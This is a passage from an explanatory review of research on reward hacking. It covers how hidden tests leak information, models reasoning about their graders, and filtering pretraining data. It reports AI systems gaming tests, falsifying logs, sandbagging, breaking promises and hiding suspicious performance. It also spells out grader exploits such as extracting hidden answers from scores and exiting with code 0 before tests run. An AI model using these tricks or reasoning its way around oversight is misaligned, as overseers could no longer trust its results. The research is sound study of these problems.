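Language-model monitors also detect cheating more easily on short contest problems. In *ImpossibleBench*, they caught 86–89% of cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, an agent described its test-fitting as "backward compatibility" and the monitor accepted the explanation. An agent's explanation can't change the result of a hidden test, and hidden tests usually cost less to run than monitors, so Gabor and colleagues suggest them as a first filter.

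Designers learn more from hidden tests that differ in kind from the visible ones. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 30 systems programming tasks in which the visible tests check single features and the hidden tests check how the features work together. The benchmark measures reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted the shortcut themselves in *BAITBENCH*. Agents build programs that predict a value from a table of data, and try to raise their score on a public test set. In one task, the public set contains the same users or devices as the training data, so an agent can score better by looking up a user's typical value than by making an honest prediction. The held-out set contains only new users, so the lookup is useless there.

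Two language-model judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, averaged over both judges and seven agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. In the task scored by accuracy, runs classed as hacks typically lost 25 percentage points between the public and the held-out set, compared with 0.5 points for other runs. In the two tasks scored by prediction error, the median error rose by 1.005 for hacks and by 0.012 for other runs.

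This separation is much cleaner than in *EvilGenie*, but the judges saw the held-out scores before deciding, so the gap helped determine the label. Prasad and colleagues call the comparison a coherence check. The designers also knew the shortcut in advance and could remove exactly that from the held-out set. Held-out data may well contain a shortcut that the designers don't know about. The size of the gap matters more than its existence, because about 70% of the runs not counted as hacks also scored slightly worse on held-out data.

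### What each score gives away

In *EvilGenie*, the agents never learned how they did on the hidden tests. When hidden tests determine the reward, however, every score gives the agent information about their contents. Suppose a grader contains ten hidden yes-or-no answers and reports how many an agent got right. The agent can find all ten without seeing the questions. It first answers "no" to everything, so its score is the number of questions whose answer is "no". In each of the next nine submissions, it changes a single answer to "yes". If the score goes up, "yes" is correct, and if it goes down, "no" is. The agent can then work out the tenth answer from the first score and get everything right by its eleventh submission.

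A grader that reports only whether all ten answers are right reveals much less. An agent could need $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ submissions to try every possible combination. By contrast, an error message that shows the expected output reveals an answer immediately.

Statisticians know this problem from holdout sets, data that researchers keep aside to check a program they have fitted to other data. The check is valid if the program doesn't depend on the holdout data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how reuse weakens it. Let $\beta$ be an upper limit on the chance that the holdout score is misleading for a program chosen without any feedback. If all the feedback so far fits into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ different histories of feedback, and each could have led to a different program. Adding up the risk over all of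 them gives

$$P(\text{misleading score})\leq 2^k\beta.$$

A score on 1,000 hidden tests, drawn at random from the inputs that matter, is misleading here if it differs from the true pass rate by more than 10 percentage points. For a single fixed program, the standard bound on the probability of a misleading score is $\beta=2e^{-20}$, or about four in a billion. After the agent has seen 20 pass-or-fail results, which carry one bit each, the bound is only 0.4%. After 28 results, it exceeds 100% and is no longer useful.

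A bound above 1 doesn't prove that the score is misleading, but *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives an attack that makes it misleading. The attack targets competitions in which contestants submit predicted labels and see their score on a public leaderboard. The attacker submits $k$ random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score at least half, and takes a majority vote for each label. If the leaderboard score uses $n$ labels, the vote's leaderboard score typically beats chance by an amount that grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. In a simulation with 4,000 such labels, the leaderboard score climbed quickly, but the same submission did no better than guessing on 8,000 other labels.

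Ordinary use can be much less harmful. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in data from a real competition with 1,785 scored submissions. But those contestants were presumably trying to solve the problem, whereas reinforcement learning optimizes only the score.

Their remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only if a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one. This makes the error grow with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of its square root. Dwork and colleagues propose a similar filter that reveals a holdout score, with noise added, only when it differs noticeably from the score on the training data. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), extra accounts weaken the Ladder because the amount of data it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

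Neither filter suits the reward in reinforcement learning very well. A policy gradient needs rewards that differ between better and worse attempts, and the Ladder would give nearly all attempts the same score. Feedback also helps honest work. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, although it raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

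An agent that attempts a task 200 times during training, and learns each time whether it passed, therefore receives up to 200 bits about that task's hidden tests. The updates make whatever passed more likely, so the agent can use this information without remembering its attempts or reasoning about the tests. Developers can keep a second set of hidden tests out of the reward, but information about these tests also leaks if developers use them to choose between training runs.

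An agent learns about hidden tests more slowly from its scores when the tasks keep changing. *FrogNano*, for example, generates new tasks during training. If an agent sees each task only a few times, it can infer little about any one set of tests from its scores, and the answers to one task don't help with the next. But the agent can still learn from what the graders have in common. If none of the hidden test suites measures running time, slow code scores as well as fast code, and the agent can learn to neglect speed without ever seeing a test.

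## What language models infer about their graders

A language model can often infer what kind of grader a task has, even when developers hide the tests, because its pretraining text describes test suites, reward models and evaluations.

### Guessing the grader from the task

Blinding keeps a model from observing some variable $V$ of the reward process, but the model may be able to infer $V$ from other information. Suppose a coding agent receives a bug report and a repository without any tests. It has read about many similar projects, so it can guess that the hidden tests will call the function named in the report, try an empty input and check the wording of the error message. These guesses may be accurate enough for the agent to write its code to fit them.

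Let $X$ be the task as the model receives it. Designers who withhold $V$ can hide at most $H(V\mid X)$, the uncertainty about $V$ that remains once the model has read the task. Suppose a test suite grades half of all training tasks and a language-model judge grades the other half, so $V$ has one bit of entropy. If the wording of a task lets the model identify the kind of grader with 95% probability, only about 0.29 bits stay hidden. To hide the rest, an eraser would have to remove the information that distinguishes coding tasks from other tasks, which the agent needs to do its work. Developers could instead filter text about grading out of the pretraining data.

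This argument shows that a model *can* form beliefs about its grader. Whether it does, and whether those beliefs affect its behavior, are empirical questions.

### Metagaming in a training run

In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya looked for such beliefs in the training of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. They use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario its task describes. The term is also used in tabletop games, where players metagame when they use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In one example, the instructions tell the model not to use code for its calculations. The model considers using it anyway, reasons that someone could see the code running, and decides to obey.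 This counts as metagaming whether the model thinks it is in training, a test or ordinary use.

They compared checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, from a stretch of reinforcement learning that targeted only capabilities and preceded any safety training. The checkpoints attempted alignment evaluations, which give a model an opportunity to lie, cheat or underperform on purpose, and hard engineering tasks from OpenAI's internal collections. An automated monitor read the chains of thought and flagged metagaming.

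Metagaming increased on both sets. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked a narrower category, in which the model remarks that it seems to be in an alignment test. These remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment evaluations, although this part of training included no alignment environments. The rate stayed at zero on the engineering tasks, so the model had not started to identify every task as an alignment test.

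Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In an evaluation called Log Falsification, the model runs a plant whose readings exceed a limit, and it can avoid penalties by reporting false numbers. Metagaming rose steadily there while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. The model also didn't get significantly better at telling, when asked afterwards, whether a transcript came from an evaluation or from real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that its inclination changed rather than its ability. This fits the pretraining argument, since it suggests that the model already had much of the relevant knowledge and that reinforcement learning made it use that knowledge more.

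The model also reasoned about oversight more when it could gain from doing so. In Sandbagging QA, it answers test questions after learning that a score above a threshold will block its deployment. Its reasoning about evaluation increased significantly over training in this version, but not in a second version, where a score *below* the threshold blocks deployment and the model has no reason to underperform.

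This reasoning can be hard to recognise. During training, the model increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be observing or scoring it, and the researchers found these terms only through extensive manual review. It also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for almost anything to do with evaluation or deception. This matters for blinding because a designer has to know which variable to erase. When the researchers pushed the model's internal activations along the direction that separates "evaluation" from "deployment", the results were mixed, and on some evaluations pushing in either direction removed the misaligned actions. The researchers concluded that this distinction was not the right concept for this model. A designer who erased it might therefore leave the model's actual beliefs about oversight largely intact.

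### What safety training changed

The released o3 went through safety training after these checkpoints. Comparing it with the last checkpoint gives very different results on three of the evaluations.

| Evaluation | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
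| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The Impossible Coding Task tests whether a model under pressure will falsely claim to have finished an impossible job. Safety training hardly reduced metagaming on this task, but on Log Falsification it nearly eliminated both metagaming and false reports. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model may have learned to report honestly for the reasons its developers intended, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. The low rate of false reports fits both explanations, because a model that has worked out that graders reward honest logs will also report honestly.

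Given the other two rows, I doubt that safety training removed the habit in general. On Sandbagging QA, metagaming more than doubled, and deliberate underperformance also became more common. But this only shows that the habit survived in some situations. To find out whether it survived on Log Falsification without appearing in the model's writing, one needs a measurement that doesn't rely on what the model writes.

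### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing the model's belief and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. The work is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

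The simplest approach is to describe the grader's preference in the prompt, and this sometimes works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the research, describes a late o3 checkpoint that was supposed to give a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But capable models often recognise such a setup as a test. In one hand-picked transcript, a model appeared indifferent to the grader because it followed the user, but it had decided to do so because it thought the graders would reward that.

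Højmark and colleagues therefore use synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on invented documents that treat some claim as true. For each belief, they write a description of a world in which it holds. A language model extracts individual facts from the description and turns them into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The model under study then trains on these documents as it would on pretraining text. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI system acting on it, so the model has no examples of the behaviour to copy.

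Most of the beliefs concern harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to build a Python list with a one-line "comprehension" or a longer loop. If a model learns that graders reward comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like comprehensions and be trying to please them instead. This ambiguity was a problem in early experiments, where a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would endorse EU law, and switched to comprehensions.

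To rule this out, the researchers set the grader against a second authority. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers feature $f$ and that another party $D$, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of outputs that have the feature, then

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. Averages over features and tasks use log-odds, replacing each rate $R$ with $\operatorname{logit}R=\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, because the raw rate of a feature that is already very common or very rare could hardly change, even in a strongly reward-seeking model.

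### What an indifferent model would do

The gap tests whether a model is indifferent to its grader's preferences. Suppose, as a simplification, that three things add up to determine the log-odds of writing a comprehension: the model's ordinary habit $b$, the pull $g$ of the grader's preference and the pull $d$ of the other party's. Then the first copy has log-odds $b+g-d$ and the second has $b-g+d$, so

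$$\Delta=(b+g-d)-(b-g+d)=2(g-d).$$

The model's habit cancels out, so for a model indifferent to its grader, $g=0$ and the gap is $-2d$. This is close to zero if the other party also has little influence, and negative if the model cares what that party wants, as a well-behaved model should when the party is a user or developer. The cleanest comparison is therefore with the party that has the least influence. As a control, Højmark and colleagues included an invented EU law on coding style, which they expected to matter least to a model writing code.

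A positive gap is evidence against indifference, but a gap near zero is weaker evidence for it, because the grader and the other party might influence the model equally, or the training might have failed to make the model act on the new beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. Even then, models that could recall a belief when asked directly did not always use it in a complex task.

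This kind of indifference is also broader than variable indifference, which would only rule out trying to influence the grader. If a grader's verdict doesn't affect what a model does, the model has no reason to tamper with the verdict. But a model with a large gap may write whatever the grader likes without trying to change the grader.

### Testing the measurement

Nobody knows in advance how reward-seeking an ordinary model is, so Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the preferences of the party it was trained to please. For example, when the grader and the user disagreed about comprehensions, the version trained to please graders had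 a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The results for the version that pleased users were less clear. On the other three sets of tasks, it favoured the grader slightly on average. The researchers attribute this to how this version was trained rather than to the measurement, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training did shift it towards the user. That is plausible, but the evidence that the method can detect when a model favours users then comes mostly from one set of tasks.

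A more independent check used two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with unit tests. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how much a grader's preference about comprehensions influenced the two reward hackers, averaging over the three opposing parties.

| Model | Grader gap, original | Grader gap, reward hacker |
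|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents did not mention editing tests, so the models apparently learned something broader than a single trick. The difference between the models matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b took to reward-seeking faster and more explicitly. The increase was fairly consistent across the other tasks and style features, though one set of tasks gave unclear results for Kimi. But this is not a full validation, because nobody knows what motivates a reward hacker. A model can hack out of a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without any general interest in its grader.

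### Growth over the o3 run

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from the same capabilities-focused o3 training that the metagaming study examined. They compared all six pairs of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) on three style features in both directions, which required training 36 separate copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints against each of the other three parties. The gaps between pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that the model just became more responsive to authorities in general. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but weaker and sometimes uncertain on longer, more realistic programming exercises.

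The most troubling result comes from an honesty evaluation in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but can complete the task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, while the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
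|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any invented documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour, while learning that the grader rewards honesty changed it drastically. This suggests that the model behaved from the start as if its grader wanted the task finished. The same pattern appeared on Log Falsification, with a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

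By this measure, the late checkpoint was far from indifferent. But the results come from a single training run and from checkpoints without safety training, so they don't describe the released o3. Invented documents about one party may also be more persuasive than those about another. This could bias any single gap, but it can't easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints that were given the same documents. The researchers checked whether later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents or more likely to recall them during longer reasoning, and found neither explanation adequate.

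The method also supports the pretraining argument more directly than the metagaming study does. Its documents imitate pretraining text and describe graders without showing anyone exploiting them. Training on these documents changed how models wrote code and whether they kept promises. Real pretraining text is much less concentrated, though. Each copy of the model was trained on roughly 20 million tokens (words or word fragments) about a single disagreement, with no other text mixed in.

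### Grader awareness inside other models

Developers have found signs that other recent models also reason about graders, sometimes without writing it down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a search for this unwritten reasoning in tens of thousands of reinforcement learning episodes. In each episode, the researchers picked 50 random points in the model's output and used a second network to translate the model's internal activations at those points into short English descriptions. A language model then judged whether the descriptions concerned a grader.

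In about 5% of episodes, they found such awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In 0.5% of episodes, the model seemed to be using this awareness to game the grader. The second figure includes episodes whose prompts did mention grading, so it isn't a subset of the first. Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. The 5% could be too low, because 50 points are a small part of most episodes. The translating network also sometimes invents things.

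Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, looks more closely at coding environments. The researchers sorted these environments by how easily a model could exploit a language-model grader. Grader awareness was more common where the grader was easier to exploit, and exploitative awareness occurred almost exclusively there. Most grader awareness was passive, such as a belief that a grader would read the code. A second method, which used simple classifiers trained on the model's activations, supported these findings. Anthropic examined a different version of the model from the one it released, and saw no reason to believe that grader awareness significantly harmed the model's alignment.

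One transcript shows why outputs alone may not reveal such reasoning. A coding agent found the reference solution in the repository's history, which the task did not forbid it to consult, then used it and explained the choice as ordinary engineering. The translated activations described reasoning that had to look like good practice, "not just 'matching the grader'". Højmark and colleagues recount a similar case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which a model that had gained access to the correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious.

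Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. In August, METR reported that agents in another OpenAI evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how the scorer worked.

Anthropic's researchers also tried something close to adversarial blinding, though on models that had already learned about graders. Højmark and colleagues report that weakening Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model had evidently been using that representation to earn reward. They also weakened representations related to being tested in Opus 4.8. In 200 simulated scenarios, the model then mentioned tests less often, but it deceived more and left out important information more often. Weakening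 unrelated representations had smaller effects in the same direction, and every change made the outputs somewhat worse, so the true effect is probably smaller than it looks. Still, the result suggests that making a trained model less aware that it may be observed is more useful for revealing bad behaviour than for preventing it.

### Knowing about a grader without serving it

Models can think about their graders without understanding them well. Schoen and Nitishinskaya count reasoning as metagaming even if it is wrong, and give the example of a model that recognises an alignment test but concludes that it should follow a dangerous instruction. During training, o3 considered a growing range of hypotheses about what one of the evaluations rewarded, and most of them must have been false. Wrong guesses make it harder for a model to exploit its grader, but they tend to earn less reward during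 training, so they offer less protection the longer training lasts.

Explicit metagaming also seems to be very rare in ordinary use. In samples of recent traffic, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it by hand in about 0.01% of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. The two rates aren't comparable because they come from different models. The model showed no awareness of being in deployment in any of the confirmed cases. Anthropic likewise found less grader awareness in deployment settings than in training. These low rates are reassuring about everyday conversations but much less so about training, when the reward process acts on the model. They also count only reasoning that the models wrote down. In targeted tests of two o3 checkpoints, Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but actions aimed at the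 grader in 39–42%, so in at least 7% the model took such actions without any reasoning about graders in its chain of thought.

The best counter-evidence is that a model can know about its grader without trying to satisfy it. A metagaming model may think about oversight and then follow other values, or even do what the grader would penalize. Successful reward hacking remained very rare in o3's training environments while its metagaming increased. In a survey that tested whether the model would hide power-seeking answers from a safety board, its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated with no significant net change.

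The original Kimi K2.5's pretraining text presumably also included a good deal about unit tests and reward models, yet its gap was only 2 points. Part of the reason may be that the invented documents concerned OpenAI's graders, which Kimi may not associate with its own. But this can't explain why the gap rose to 15 points after Redwood's training, since both versions were given the same pretraining text and invented documents. Only the version Redwood trained had earned reward by editing tests. The same holds for the two versions of gpt-oss-120b, and probably for the early and late checkpoints of o3. Pretraining seems to give models the knowledge they need to guess at a grader, while reinforcement learning strongly influences whether they act on it.

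## Filtering knowledge of training out of a model

A developer could answer the pretraining argument by removing the relevant text from the training data. Filtering keeps the network from learning the information, whereas adversarial blinding and concept erasure work on what it has already learned to represent. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, a LessWrong post, proposes filtering out text that would teach AI systems about themselves and the people who test them.

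The post considers a model with goals its developers did not intend, which behaves well in training only so that they won't change those goals. To do this, the model has to know that it is in training, how training changes it, roughly what kind of network it is, that it will later be deployed with fewer constraints, and what its overseers encourage. Hiding from an evaluation requires more knowledge, such as that researchers can inspect its internal activations. The post argues that a model could hardly work all this out from scratch.

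### What would have to go

| Knowledge to remove | Where a model reads about it | Cost of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| How reinforcement learning works | Textbooks, research papers, course notes | No help with machine-learning work, and less high-quality technical text |
| How graders are written | Testing libraries, code repositories, guidelines for raters | A coding model can't write, run or repair tests |
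| How developers evaluate and monitor models | Safety papers, system cards, forum posts | Little help with safety research |
| That people train language models at all | News, fiction, everyday conversation | Wrong answers about AI, including about the model itself |

Removing safety papers and forum posts would sacrifice the least, since they make up a tiny fraction of the trillions of words in a training set. Knowledge of graders is harder to remove. In one known hack, a program calls `sys.exit(0)` before the tests have run. The program then ends with exit code 0, which signals success, and a poorly designed test harness records a pass. A filter can remove articles that describe this trick, but a model can reinvent it from just two facts that it needs for ordinary coding, that code 0 means success and that a program can end itself early.

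### How well filtered ignorance holds

In the closest large experiment, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025, *Deep Ignorance*) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on subjects related to biological weapons. They used another model to list characteristic terms from 24,453 documents on those subjects. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker filter sent the flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, which restored about half of them.

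Measuring what a filtered model doesn't know is difficult because a model can often guess the answer to a multiple-choice question from the options. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models performed at chance in that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. Anthropic likewise reports that filtering pretraining data with a classifier reduced a model's harmful knowledge without degrading its other capabilities.

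O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. These models resisted relearning the material far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, but it quickly stopped working even when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text.

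Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

Other experiments make filtering look weaker. *DETER* (2026) filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to about a billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. That is far less than the 300 million tokens in the other study, but the two studies measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by learning its vocabulary and style without learning which mutation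 makes a particular virus spread. In *Under the Influence* (2026), removing the text that supported a set of facts lowered small models' accuracy on those facts by only 3.7 points with one corpus and 3.2 with another. Those models did poorly on the full set of facts anyway, so they may have had little accuracy to lose.

Filters also miss documents. Suppose a training set contains a million documents on reinforcement learning and graders, and a filter removes 99% of them. At 500 tokens each, the remaining 10,000 documents hold 5 million tokens, or 50 times what the model in *DETER* needed to catch up. This comparison gives some idea of how good the filter has to be, though it is too pessimistic, because a model learns less from documents scattered through a huge corpus than from the same text in one concentrated dose.

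### Inferring what the filter removed

Even a filter that removes every explicit statement of a fact can leave hints about it in other documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can work out a censored fact from documents that each reveal only a little of it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but no document said so, and every known city was at least 2,000 km from it. When asked which city a name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average across five such places. They could also often pick the typical local food from a list that included food from neighbouring countries.

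In another of the five tasks, each document gave the result of a single coin flip. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, so no single document could show which coin was flipped. The models' stated probabilities were poor in absolute terms, but the researchers could still use them to tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all 8 for GPT-4.

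The conditions were favourable because the models trained on thousands of documents that contained only hints, and nearly every hint included the name of the thing to infer. When the researchers left out the names and mixed two arithmetic functions together, the models did only somewhat better than the baseline. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that mattered for safety. But GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, and the researchers suggested that the ability may grow with scale.

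Later work leaves the question of scale open. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) gave models of different sizes the same additional text about a taxonomy and tested how far they generalised from it. Larger models generalised less, both in a family ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and in one ranging from 1 to 7 billion. However, models generalised more strongly if they had first learned more about language in general, and all the models tested are tiny by current standards.

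There is more evidence on the simpler skill of combining two facts that the model has learned outright. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models that could not write out their reasoning failed completely when the two facts came from separate documents, but had some success when both appeared in the same document. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models often retrieve the linking fact internally but do not use it. *ImplicitHop* (2026) found that large current models, with written reasoning switched off, correctly answered 37–64% of questions that required two known facts from memory, and at most 12% of those that required four or more. When the prompt supplied the facts and used invented names, they got at least 94% right for chains of up to three facts. The evidence is still changing, though. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*,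 Evans (2026) recommends starting with recent posts by Ryan Greenblatt, which he calls a notable update on past work.

These results suggest that articles which spell out a grader hack are worth removing from the training data, even if every fact the hack relies on stays in. An article on the `sys.exit(0)` trick states the two facts together, while a model that hasn't read it has to connect them itself. But a model can do that easily when it is allowed to write out its reasoning, as current coding agents are, so the filter may only move the inference into the chain of thought. That would still be useful, because a monitor can read the inference there, at least as long as the model writes plainly.

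### Documents about reward hacking

Text about training may also affect what a model is inclined to do. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining several Anthropic models on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described Claude as often hacking its reward, and the other described it as never doing so. Both sets discussed reward hacking about equally often, and neither contained an example of it. The researchers then gave the models tasks that encouraged cheating, such as writing a glowing but supposedly technical review of a phone.

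| Model | Reward hacking before | After documents on a hacking Claude | After documents on an honest Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The second-largest model showed no increase after training on invented documents about a hacking Claude, and the researchers don't know why. Flagrant cheating stayed very rare. When Haiku's post-training had taught it only to format its answers, the version trained on documents about a hacking Claude tried to overwrite the function that tested its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the version trained without invented documents. More realistic post-training then reduced such cheating to roughly zero and left only weak traces of the other effects.

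Hu and colleagues trained models whose post-training had suppressed nearly all reasoning about reward in a toy environment that encouraged hacking. All of the models hacked more afterwards, but those previously trained on documents about Claude hacking reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others. The documents seem to have left a disposition that reinforcement learning could bring back.

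This work is preliminary and used a very large amount of text, up to 150 million tokens. It is also only indirect evidence for filtering, because both groups of models were trained on documents about reward hacking, and the documents differed in what they claimed about Claude. The honest-Claude documents lowered the rate of hacking without keeping anything secret. In the largest model, they also raised the share of responses that included reasoning about reward from 0.5% to 2.2%, probably because some of the documents argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward.

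### Pretraining with less text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did remove text, using a blocklist to take out most discussion of AI, which was 9.30% of the pretraining data. They compared a model trained on the remaining data with the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. Two other models were trained on the unfiltered data plus about 1% of invented documents, in which AI systems facing high-stakes choices behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the model itself. The invented documents covered the scenarios in the first column below but not those in the second.

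| Pretraining data | Bad action, scenarios covered | Bad action, scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and their benefit remained after post-training. When both models had received identical post-training and a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered data. Filtering reduced general ability only slightly, with the average score over seven benchmarks falling from 0.49 to 0.48.

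These results warrant caution because the unfiltered model's 45% is close to the 50% expected from random choice, each kind of data had one training run, and the models were too weak to carry out any of the plans they chose. Their post-training also included no reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, the stage where coding agents are trained against graders. The test measures which action a model picks when told it is an AI assistant, and a model that knows a lot about how people evaluate it can still pick well.

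After post-training, the model that had read the bad examples behaved better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They still think selective filtering could be useful, for example to remove detailed accounts of how developers monitor a chain of thought, which could help a model infer when someone is reading its reasoning.

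### Keeping safety research out of the data

*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* starts with a blunt approach, dropping the main alignment forums and all machine-learning preprints, which by the post's rough guess would remove about 80% of the unwanted material. A commenter thought removing whole sites was too crude and preferred using a language model to find text on narrow topics, such as how people test AIs for deception. Another post, *On excluding dangerous information from training*, argues for withholding hazardous material in fields such as cybersecurity and mentions AI safety only as a possible further category.

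Others propose controlling the material at its source. *Consider keeping your threat models private* cites the results of Hu and colleagues as a reason to limit public discussion of highly novel or especially catastrophic threats, but otherwise supports openness. Authors can also add a canary string, a unique code that lets developers find a page and exclude it from training data. This depends on each author's cooperation, and the code usually gets lost when somebody quotes, translates or summarises the page, as often happens with safety research. Tice and colleagues could draw their scenarios from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters.

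The most practical objection is that a model ignorant of safety research is a poor assistant for safety researchers. The removal proposal suggests that developers could train and check a filtered model, then fine-tune a closely monitored copy on alignment research that still excludes the exact evaluation protocols. *Deep Ignorance* points to another option for a company that runs its model on its own servers, which is to give trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers. This works because filtered models can still use what they read in a prompt, the same weakness that defeats filtering for an openly released model.

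Another objection to filtering is that a model may still find hacks by chance during training and, without any background on reward hacking, draw the wrong lesson from being rewarded for them. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) shows that how a model interprets hacking strongly affects what else it learns. Its models hacked their training environments in over 99% of cases and also became misaligned in other ways. When a single line in the prompt presented hacking as acceptable, they hacked just as much, but the other misalignment fell by 75–90%. The paper explains that models learn from pretraining to associate reward hacking with misalignment, so learning to hack leads to other misalignment.

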